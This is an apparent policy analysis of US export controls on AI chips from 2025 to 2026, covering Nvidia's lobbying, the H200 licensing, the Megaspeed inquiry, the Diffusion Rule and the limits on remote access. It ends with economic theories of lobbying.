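Nvidia and AMD wanted to sell to China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the case to Trump in person. The Dutch company ASML, which makes machines for printing circuits onto silicon, also sells to China and expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from there. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, warned that mandatory chip tracking could be costly, according to The Straits Times' *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely*.

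Some of Nvidia's largest customers took the other side. Advanced chips were scarce in 2025, and any that Nvidia sold to Alibaba were unavailable to American cloud companies. In November, the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft and Amazon supported Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority. The AI laboratory Anthropic, which argued for chip controls on security grounds but also competes with Chinese laboratories, supported the bill too. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also campaigned for it.

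The Dutch and Japanese governments restricted exports of some chipmaking tools in 2023 under American pressure. But they had less reason than the United States to accept further losses for their own manufacturers, because the chips that American controls protect are mostly American products.

Each side's spending is hard to compare because American lobbying law requires a firm to report its total spending each quarter and the issues it lobbied on, but not how much it spent on each issue. The $5 million that Banks claimed Nvidia spent against his bill may therefore include spending on other issues. The reports also omit some ways of gaining influence. Huang told senators in December 2026 that he had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom, five times Banks's figure, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

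### How the GAIN AI Act dropped out of the 2025 defence bill

The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but the House did not. Negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep the provision, so Nvidia only had to persuade them to leave it out and didn't need to win a vote in either chamber.

Huang met Trump and visited the Capitol while negotiators were finalising the defence bill. He told reporters that the proposed chip measure would be detrimental to the United States. Eastland reports that the White House supported Nvidia's campaign and that the final bill omitted the measure. Days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

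The White House's support makes it hard to judge how much the lobbying achieved. Trump wanted to sell the H200, so he had his own reasons to oppose a law that would slow the sales. But Huang had spent months making his case to Trump and may have helped form that view. Microsoft and Amazon could afford to match Nvidia's campaign, but they relied on Nvidia for chips, which may have made them reluctant to fight it openly.

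Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, says the ballroom donation came months before the H200 decision. At the December 2026 hearing, Senator Chris Van Hollen accused Huang of using a "cozy, backscratching" relationship with Trump to compromise national security. The donation's timing is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that the money influenced the decision. The same is true of Loral's donations and its satellite licence in 1998.

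### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

The H200's processing score is about 15,800, the same as the H800's and 6.7 times the H20's. It can also read from memory 20 per cent faster than the H20. Lutnick's argument about Nvidia's fourth-best chip did not apply to the H200, which was only one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 in return for a 25 per cent share, up from the reported 15 per cent for the H20. The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review for chips with a performance score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 falls within those limits, as does AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900 and reads at 6,000 gigabytes a second. Officials therefore appear to have set the limits to fit products that the two companies already sold. This resembles regulatory capture, but without evidence that Nvidia or AMD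 helped choose the numbers, it can't be distinguished from an ordinary decision to allow two known products.

The rule also required an exporter to certify that the sale would not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The buyer had to show that it had adequate security procedures and would not use the chips for military purposes. Total sales of a chip to China could not exceed half of its American sales, measured by processing power.

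The requirement to protect American orders had the same aim as the GAIN AI Act, but it was in a BIS rule rather than in a statute, as Banks had wanted. BIS could remove the requirement by amending the rule, whereas only Congress could have repealed the act.

The change in December 2025 was closer to a reversal than to erosion. A single decision made the most powerful chip that Nvidia could realistically hope to sell China almost seven times as powerful, whereas the loosening of the computer limits took six years. The old thresholds did remain on the books, as they would under erosion.

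### Licences approved and chips delivered

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing figures in November 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million H200 and MI325X chips to companies with Chinese ties. By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications, about a quarter of the number requested.

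The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies accounted for 31 per cent of the approved chips, and the Pentagon has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military. Although such ties do not show that a company would give the army its chips, they make it harder to rely on a buyer's promise not to use them for military purposes, especially when American inspectors have had trouble checking even where exported computers are in China.

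An approved licence doesn't guarantee a sale. Nvidia said in August 2026 that its revenue from chips for Chinese data centres was near zero, The Straits Times reports. The $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned in China in the three months to October came from less advanced chips. If Chinese companies had bought every approved chip at, say, $25,000 each, they would have spent about $22 billion, and the American government would have received $5.5 billion.

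The American licensing process explains part of the gap. Nvidia told the Associated Press that review and licensing had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and volume limits. Each chip also had to pass through the United States for testing before it went to China. In November, after Huang's resignation, Nvidia stopped shipping H200s, although it still held approvals.

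The Chinese government also limited purchases. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents not to bring in H200s. Later that month it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for selected companies.

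H20 sales are the best sign that American licences were not the only obstacle. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the three months to October 2025, after the administration had agreed to license them. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that large orders had not come through because of geopolitical issues and stronger Chinese competition. However, the applications for 3.4 million H200-class chips suggest that Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's and AMD's products when they could get chips much more powerful than the H20. The applications may overstate firm orders, since a supplier that expects partial approval has reason to ask for more than it needs.

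### Whether the controls protect Huawei

Nvidia's main argument for selling to China was that export controls help Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips. If Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei, which can use the money to improve its chips. More programmers then learn to write software for Huawei's chips, which makes the next customer less likely to want Nvidia's. On this argument, an American export control would protect a young Chinese industry the way a Chinese tariff would. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* adds that revenue from legal sales pays for research that keeps American companies ahead.

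This argument assumes that demand limits Huawei's sales more than manufacturing capacity does. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Some private estimates were several times higher. BIS had approved 879,868 foreign chips by May 2026, more than four years of Huawei's production by Kessler's figure, and each H200 was considerably more powerful than Huawei's best chip at the time. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, Nvidia's chips add to China's computing power without taking many sales from Huawei.

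The shortage may not last, because Huawei's suppliers are trying to increase production. American and allied limits on chipmaking tools slow that effort, so the case for restricting finished chips depends partly on restricting the tools. If Chinese factories could obtain the tools freely, Huawei would be able to supply the customers it gained from a ban on Nvidia's chips.

Beijing's limits on purchases further weaken Nvidia's case. The Chinese government was already protecting Huawei by discouraging companies from buying the American chips that Washington allowed, and BIS could not open that market by approving more licences. But American policy may have encouraged Beijing's limits. Chinese companies had lost access to the A100, A800, H800 and H20 in turn, so their government had good reason to doubt that the H200 would remain available. The frequent changes may have helped Huawei more than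 even a fairly strict but stable limit would have.

### Huang's resignation and the Megaspeed inquiry

Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after news reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and rented computing power to Chinese firms. American authorities suspect Alice Huang of spying for China and Megaspeed of helping China obtain restricted chips. Beijing has denied that she is a spy, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*. Jensen Huang has said that he did not believe she was a spy and that he gave her no sensitive information.

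The scandal made the Commerce Department's enforcement a political issue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticised the department for delaying restrictions on Megaspeed. Legislators also criticised Lutnick because the administration had refused to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist. Yet on 20 November Bessent said the existing chip restrictions were sufficient because the administration had just limited remote access. Trump said he still had confidence in Lutnick.

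Nvidia's board voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate Huang, although its chairman had said the board did not intend to bring him back, according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026). Trump had called for his return the day before. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump cited an assurance from the attorney general that officials had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Vice President JD Vance had also offered to have officials reassure the board, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

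Trump acknowledged that the falling stock market was one reason for his support. Nvidia was so valuable that trouble at the company could lower share prices across the market, which gave him an interest in its success independent of lobbying. The satellite industry was small and had no comparable leverage when Congress turned against it in 1998.

### What the hearings established

Huang answered questions from two House committees in a closed session on 1 December and appeared before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. He told the senators that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China, though a year earlier he had said Nvidia had found no diversion. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and not knowingly sent chips to China, and he blamed a supply chain in which the chips passed through several buyers.

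He also said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips, though both Nvidia and the Justice Department were still investigating. Nvidia had tried to inspect its chips at Megaspeed, but Megaspeed blocked some of the checks. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a list of companies Nvidia would not sell to. Teter did this in June 2025, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Huang had learned of government inquiries into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", at least five months earlier.

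What Nvidia knew during that time could matter legally. The Business Times explains that export law treats a deliberate effort to avoid learning of a violation as knowledge of it. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness". Nobody had charged Huang or Nvidia by early December.

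The testimony also raised doubts about who was responsible for export compliance. Legislators said that Huang had described Teter as responsible, but that Teter had told them he was not. When Nvidia reinstated Huang in November, it had also announced a new board committee on national security and export controls and a search for a chief compliance officer, according to Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review*.

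Members of both parties also criticised the government at the hearing. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why the government had let Nvidia put national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he declined to appear on 17 December.

### Nvidia's changed position

Nvidia had opposed new limits for most of 2026. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or weaken the chip provisions in the new defence bill. The report comes from a small news site and deserves some caution, but it is consistent with Nvidia's 2025 campaign.

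On 30 November Nvidia announced it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its chip-tracking software. An industry group that included Nvidia had previously said tracking might not be technically feasible. Nvidia also said it was open to supporting government limits on exports of advanced chips to American adversaries, which The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, called a notable shift.

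The timing suggests that Nvidia wanted to influence the bills and improve its position before Huang testified. It also had little left to lose in China, because it had stopped shipping the H200 and told investors to expect no revenue from the country, and Trump already opposed selling Blackwell chips there. Harley-Davidson made a similarly small concession in 1987, when it gave up the last and smallest year of its tariff. Nvidia had much more to lose from limits on renting its chips to Chinese companies abroad. It had warned in July that a bill on remote access could have a "material impact" on its business.

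### The AI Overwatch and Match bills

The scandal gave Banks another chance to restrict chip sales by statute. His AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling chips as powerful as Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also covers remote access. The bill was already moving before Huang resigned, and the Senate had included it in its version of the defence bill, along with the Match Act and the Chip Security Act, which deals with tracking. The scandal seems to have removed opposition to these measures more than it created support for them.

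The AI Overwatch Act would treat advanced chip sales more like arms sales by letting Congress block licences, according to The Business Times. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Congress would have 30 days to do so. If the process follows the one for arms sales, Congress would have to pass a resolution that the president could veto. Congress has never stopped an arms sale that way. A review period would still force officials to disclose a proposed sale beforehand, whereas the House committee published the H200 figures six months after the approvals.

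Under the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking tools, American officials would first ask allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their own controls. Faisal says the allies would have 150 days to do so. If the talks failed, the administration would apply American controls to foreign companies' sales. European governments resisted a similar approach in the Soviet pipeline dispute of the early 1980s, but the United States may have more leverage over ASML because ASML's machines contain American technology that would be hard to replace.

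The toolmakers won one change to the Match Act. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the revised bill would allow it with American permission. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, so the executive branch could relax this restriction by approving more service requests.

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not released or passed the final defence bill. Senator Tim Scott had agreed the day before to include the three measures, which needed no other leader's approval after his, and Eastland's sources expected the text within days. Republican leaders also had reason to act before Democrats took control of both chambers in January. But the ban on Blackwell sales might not bind a future president. If it began at the end of December 2026 and lasted only the minimum 18 months, it would expire in June 2028, about seven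 months before Trump's term ends.

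## Country limits on AI chips, 2025 to 2026

The United States has also tried to control AI chip exports to countries other than China, because Chinese companies can buy chips through those countries or rent them there. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped the computing power that most countries could import. The Trump administration dropped the caps before anyone had to comply, then negotiated separately with some of those countries. In November 2026 it restricted shipments to five countries and limited what data centres could rent to Chinese companies.

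| Date | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with three country tiers | Never enforced, mostly removed in November 2026 |
| May 2025 | Chip agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Carried out through individual licences |
| January 2026 | House passes the Remote Access Security Act | Not law |
| November 2026 | Licences for five more countries and for large rentals to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November, open to comment until 19 January 2027 |

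### Three tiers and a cap on computing power

The AI Diffusion Rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for low-risk buyers. It sorted countries into tiers and capped the total that some could buy. The 1996 export limits on computers also used tiers, but they restricted the speed of each machine.

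| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan | No licence for companies based there, if they certified how they would use the chips |
| Middle | About 120, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* | Licences normally granted up to a cap, then refused |
| Bottom | China, Russia, Iran and others under an American arms embargo, plus Macau | Licences normally refused |

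Malaysia was in the middle tier. Until the end of 2027, BIS would normally approve licences for chips with a combined processing score of up to 790 million. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so Malaysia could have bought 50,000 of them, or 25,000 chips twice as powerful. The cap could double if the Malaysian government gave the United States suitable security assurances.

Companies in Malaysia could also get chips outside the national cap. A data-centre operator that passed a security review would receive its own allowance, which would rise every quarter until 2027. A small buyer could import some chips without a licence.

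| Route into Malaysia | Limit on total processing score | Equivalent in H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licences, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, with government assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One vetted operator, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One vetted operator, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One vetted operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |
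| One small buyer, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |

Two vetted operators could therefore have owned 640,000 H200s in Malaysia by 2027, almost 13 times the national cap. The cap mainly restricted companies that had not passed a review. BIS set the operators' allowances so that they would lag about a year behind the computing power it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

American cloud companies could apply for a separate permission to build data centres in most of the world. Companies with this permission had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could place no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the top tier. A company with a million H200s could have put up to 70,000 in Malaysia.

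The rule also covered model weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a model. Developers needed a licence to send abroad the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and BIS would normally refuse one for users based outside the top tier. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public. It also exempted any private model less capable than the best public one, so the threshold would rise automatically as public models improved. In 1999, the Defense Department had rejected automatic increases for computers. The rule did not restrict customers who used a model over the internet without receiving its weights.

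### Who opposed the caps and who defended them

Nvidia criticized the rule the day it appeared, arguing that limits on sales to friendly countries would weaken American companies without making the United States safer. Oracle, which rents out computing power around the world, warned that customers in the middle tier would turn to Chinese suppliers.

Chinese suppliers could not have replaced American ones quickly. The head of BIS thought Huawei could make at most 200,000 chips in 2025, a thirtieth of the 6 million H200s allowed under caps of 50,000 for each of about 120 countries. Most middle-tier countries would probably never have reached their caps. The caps mattered to the few that planned very large data centres, including Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, and those were valuable customers for Nvidia and Oracle.

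Microsoft said in January 2025 that it could meet the rule's security standards, and in February it asked the new administration to keep them but remove the caps. It argued that customers in countries such as Poland and India would hesitate to rely on American technology if they thought the supply might run out.

Governments disliked being in the middle tier as well as the caps. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 partners, and Poland and Portugal were among the 17 left out. Two European commissioners responded that every member should be able to buy American chips without limits. Their objection was reasonable, because goods move freely within the European Union and a company might have had to choose a data centre site based on the country's tier.

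Anthropic supported the rule in April 2025. It argued that computing power was one of the main American advantages over China, and that smugglers were already moving chips through other countries. It wanted larger allowances for countries that signed security agreements. It also wanted a lower limit on purchases without a licence, because a smuggler could set up ten companies and order 1,700 H200s through each. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since the controls would hold back its Chinese competitors.

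### An end two days before the deadline

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS also promised a formal rescission and a replacement.

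Neither came for 18 months. The rule stayed in the regulations, and companies could not be sure which of its parts restated older requirements that still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that one older requirement did still apply. Exporters needed a licence to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as they had since 2023, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026).

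The November 2026 rule then formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept two parts. One lets companies send chips abroad for manufacturing without a licence. The other extends American export rules to certain foreign-made chips, wherever they are shipped, if their makers used American technology.

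### Whether early compliance would have saved the rule

The rule may have been easy to abandon because no firm had yet invested in complying with it. A company that had spent $50 million on security to become a vetted operator would have had a reason to defend the rule, because abolishing vetting would let competitors sell the same service without that expense.

Companies had good reason to wait. Public comments were due on 15 May 2025, the day compliance began, so a company that acted early might have paid to meet requirements that BIS later changed. The new president also took office a week after the rule appeared.

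But companies don't always defend a rule after paying to comply with it. Software firms filed key-recovery plans in the 1990s but still wanted the encryption limits removed. Nvidia designed three chips for China to fit American limits and continued to oppose them. Microsoft was well placed to become a vetted operator, yet it asked the government to drop the caps. If the rule had lasted longer, companies might have come to support vetting, but probably not the caps.

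Such a quick reversal required a change of administration, since the Biden administration was unlikely to abandon its own rule after four months. But the change was not enough on its own, because the Trump administration kept other Biden controls. One of these, which BIS issued in the same week as the Diffusion Rule, required chip factories to check whether their customers were ordering restricted AI chips. The Trump administration tightened it in November 2026.

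Companies had to obey the factory rule within weeks, so its survival is consistent with the idea that compliance protects a rule. But it was much narrower than the Diffusion Rule and did not place about 120 countries in a second tier. Broad opposition to the Diffusion Rule probably mattered more than the lack of investment. The new president could end it without a vote, and doing so pleased Nvidia, the cloud companies and many foreign governments.

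Over the next 18 months, companies invested heavily in data centres that benefited from the absence of caps. HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* reports that this gap allowed capacity to grow in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent it. The delay therefore made a later restriction more costly for data-centre owners and gave them more reason to oppose it.

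### The agreements with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule. Nvidia announced that it would sell 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, a state-backed AI company there. Two days later, on the day the caps would have taken effect, American and Emirati leaders announced plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement could let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Under the rule, ordinary licences would have allowed the country 50,000 H200s over three years.

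Exporters still needed approval from BIS after these announcements, because it had required licences for advanced chips going to both countries since 2023. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised Humain and the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. A GB300 is more than twice as powerful as an H200, so each company's share had a combined score above 1.1 billion, more than the Diffusion Rule's ordinary cap for a whole country. Either company might have been allowed as much under the old rule if it had been vetted as an operator, but the amount would have followed a published schedule that applied to every vetted operator.

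Trump's July 2025 order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, also created a programme in which the Commerce Department would invite groups of companies to propose packages of chips, data centres, models and applications to sell abroad. The government could then help the chosen groups with financing and diplomacy. The companies still had to follow export controls, so the programme did not replace the abandoned caps. But the Commerce Department, which is responsible for limiting chip exports, now had another reason to approve them.

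### The November 2026 limits on five countries

The administration's replacement for the Diffusion Rule singled out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS said presented "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The new rule sets no cap on computing power. BIS reviews applications case by case and considers the country's own export controls and its cooperation with American enforcement, as Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* reports. This gives officials more freedom than the Diffusion Rule did, but a Malaysian company cannot calculate in advance how many chips it can buy.

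Chips going to American-owned companies are exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter reports the shipments. HeadTopics' *US tightens AI chip export rules* names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as beneficiaries. Under the Diffusion Rule, Microsoft could have placed only 7 per cent of its computing power in Malaysia, but the new exemption has no such limit. Favouring American companies has a security reason, because American officials can investigate and punish them more easily than foreign ones. But the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over their local competitors, and therefore a reason to defend the licence requirement.

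The restrictions had an immediate effect in Malaysia, which has approved about $95 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Shares of two companies that build data centres there fell almost 20 per cent the next day, according to NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries*. An analyst also said an earlier American chip rule had delayed contracts by six to seven months. If the analyst meant the Diffusion Rule, that rule affected investment even though nobody ever had to comply with it.

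Singapore's position is different because most of the chips sold there are used elsewhere. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that the country accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue but used only 1 per cent of the chips. Singapore's prime minister expected the country to lose some trade in re-exported chips, but was more concerned about supplies for local companies.

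The new rule followed Treasury Secretary Bessent's criticism of the Commerce Department. Trump defended Commerce Secretary Lutnick, saying he had been trying to avoid damaging relations with China, according to Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026). Nvidia lobbied against the rule, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Chip controls tightened once drafting had moved out of Commerce, as satellite controls had tightened when licensing moved out of the department. The following week, the administration added Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the Nvidia scandal, to its trade blacklist, along with subsidiaries in Thailand and Malaysia.

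### How the limit on renting works

Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

The November rule sets the limit on such rentals at 12 million points of processing power, the combined score of about 750 H200s. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies based in China or other embargoed countries more than that. BIS adds together the capacity of linked data centres, so operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work between them. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, which would be awkward for training one large model but less so for running finished models.

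A supplier must ask who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the operator won't answer, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. The limit can also apply to chips already installed. If a Malaysian operator bought 5,000 H200s for local customers and later decided to rent them to a Chinese laboratory, it would need a licence for the new use, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

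Operators already above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops and social media companies. The Tech Portal reports that Chinese AI companies were already trying to reserve foreign capacity before the rule appeared.

### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS may lack the legal power to control remote chip rentals. The Export Control Reform Act covers the movement of goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents a chip remotely receives none of them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing power "would not be subject to the EAR", the bureau's export regulations.

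The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question by adding remote access to the activities BIS can regulate, license and penalise. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsored a Senate version, but the act had not become law by 18 November. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to start again.

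Two members of the House proposed a weaker measure in June 2026. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes their Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Companies would have little commercial reason to report paying customers.

BIS had argued for the Remote Access Security Act, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agency thought it needed new powers. But in the November rule, BIS claimed that many of these rentals had been illegal since 2023, because its rules already barred exports of chips "for an entity" based in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly say this ban covered rented computing power. The claim could expose data-centre owners to penalties for contracts they thought were legal.

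A statute would give the limit a firmer legal basis but might not make it last. BIS would still decide how much computing power a Chinese company could rent and which operators received licences, and both decisions would remain open to lobbying.

### One rule for many countries, or a deal for each

A common cap and a series of separate deals encourage different parties to lobby. If BIS had raised the Diffusion Rule's cap from 50,000 H200s to 60,000, each middle-tier country could have bought 10,000 more, and Nvidia could have sold up to 1.2 million more in total. Nvidia therefore had the strongest reason to seek a higher common cap. In a separate deal, a government can keep the whole benefit for its own country and can offer investment or diplomatic support in return.

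The Diffusion Rule also allowed deals, since governments could double their caps by giving security assurances, but the maximum increase was public. The Emirati and Saudi negotiations had no published limit, so outsiders have a harder time telling whether a large allowance reflects a country's security measures or its relationship with the White House.

Deals with individual governments also divide the opponents of a restriction. The common cap gave about 120 governments and the chip companies the same rule to oppose, and one decision removed it. A government with its own agreement has less reason to oppose limits on its neighbours, and may benefit if data-centre developers build in its territory instead. Small textile exporters had similarly defended quotas because they limited Chinese exports.

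The November 2026 rule leaves many openings for separate treatment. Holland & Knight reports that the rule requires licences for the Emirates but exempts transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. BIS can also add countries to the list of five. An earlier press report named Norway and South Africa as targets, but neither is in the final rule, and there is no evidence that lobbying removed them. Singapore began seeking its own arrangement almost at once. On 17 November, two days before the rule took effect, one of its ministers met the head of BIS, and they agreed to work on keeping advanced American technology available to users in Singapore.

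## Who gains, who pays, and what lobbying theory predicts

Economists and political scientists have several theories about which groups get the trade rules they want. Most concern tariffs, so they need some adjustment to explain an export control. The table compares the cases, with a separate row for each of the four American import restraints. Where it lists the public as gaining, the gain is in security and nobody has measured it.

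| Case | Who gained | Who paid | Legal form | Who could change it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile quotas | Manufacturers in rich countries, licence holders, small exporting countries | Clothing buyers, efficient Chinese firms | Treaty | Member governments together | Ended on schedule in 2005, with limits on China until 2008 |
| Motorcycles | Harley-Davidson | Riders, Japanese manufacturers | Safeguard | President | Ended six months early |
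| Memory chips | Japanese chipmakers, Texas Instruments, Micron | Computer makers | Agreement with Japan | Both governments | Minimum prices ended on schedule |
| Steel, 2002 | Steelmakers and their workers | Steel users, foreign steelmakers | Safeguard | President | Ended more than 15 months early |
| Solar panels | Panel makers with American factories | Solar developers | Safeguard | President, up to an eight-year limit | Ended at the limit, replaced ten months later |
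| CoCom | The public | Exporters in member countries | Informal agreement | Members together | Eroded in the 1970s, tightened after 1979, ended in 1994 |
| Computers | The public | Computer makers | Regulation, partly fixed by statute | President | Civilian threshold rose 27-fold in six years |
| Encryption | Intelligence and police agencies | Software firms, banks | Regulation | President | Limit on key length gone for most buyers by 2000 |
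| Satellites | The public, foreign competitors | Satellite and parts makers | Statute | Congress | Stricter rules lasted 15 years |
| AI chips for China | The public, American chip buyers, perhaps Huawei | Nvidia, AMD | Regulation | President | Tightened until April 2025, then loosened |
| Country limits on AI chips | The public, and American cloud companies from 2026 | Nvidia, Oracle, foreign data centres | Regulation | President | Caps never enforced, narrower limits from November 2026 |

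Every import restraint made money for some firms, but few companies stood to gain from the export controls. American officials loosened all four controls they could change without Congress or the allies. Satellites, which only Congress could release, stayed under arms-export rules for 15 years. Legal form may not fully explain the difference, because the satellite industry was also much smaller and less influential than the computer industry.

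### Why a few large firms usually win

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) is the main source of the argument that ten steelmakers will organise more effectively than 50 million households. The memory-chip dispute fits this argument well. The minimum prices cost buyers far more than American chipmakers gained, yet the computer makers had little influence until they founded their own group.

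The statistical evidence is mixed. Staiger and Tabellini (1991), in *Rules versus Discretion in Trade Policy*, studied 40 decisions by American presidents on whether to grant safeguards, 15 of which granted protection. As Olson would expect, the size of the American market for the product, a rough measure of what protection would cost buyers, had no significant effect. But industries dominated by a few firms were no more likely to win protection than others, and industries with large factories were often less likely to. One possible reason is that politicians care about votes, and an industry of many small firms may look more deserving than one of a few large firms.

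George Stigler's article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) added that industries often seek regulation themselves, because a rule can keep out their competitors. China's textile licences did this for the firms that held them. Exporters subject to controls usually want them removed, so Stigler's theory applies only when a rule restricts some firms more than others. The exemption for American-owned data centres in the November 2026 chip rule may be an example, though there is no evidence that the cloud companies drafted it.

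### A formula for bought protection

Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, modelled the bargain between politicians and lobbies. The politicians in their model care about both the contributions they collect and the welfare of voters. Lobbies offer contributions in return for favourable trade policy, and the tariff on each product follows this formula:

t/(1 + t) = [(I − α)/(a + α)] × (z/e)

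| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| t | Tariff rate | To be calculated |
| I | 1 if the industry has a lobby, 0 if it doesn't | 1 |
| α | Share of the population that some lobby represents | 0.1 |
| a | Weight of public welfare relative to contributions | 20 |
| z | Domestic output divided by imports | 4 |
| e | Percentage fall in imports when their price rises by 1 per cent | 2 |

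The first fraction is 0.9 ÷ 20.1, or about 0.045, and the second is 4 ÷ 2, or 2. Their product is about 0.09, which gives a tariff of 9.8 per cent. If domestic output is only twice imports, z is 2 and the tariff falls to 4.7 per cent. The tariff rises with z because a larger industry gains more from each price rise, and a tariff on a smaller volume of imports does less harm to the country. A higher e lowers the tariff because buyers give up more of the imports they wanted, which increases the harm.

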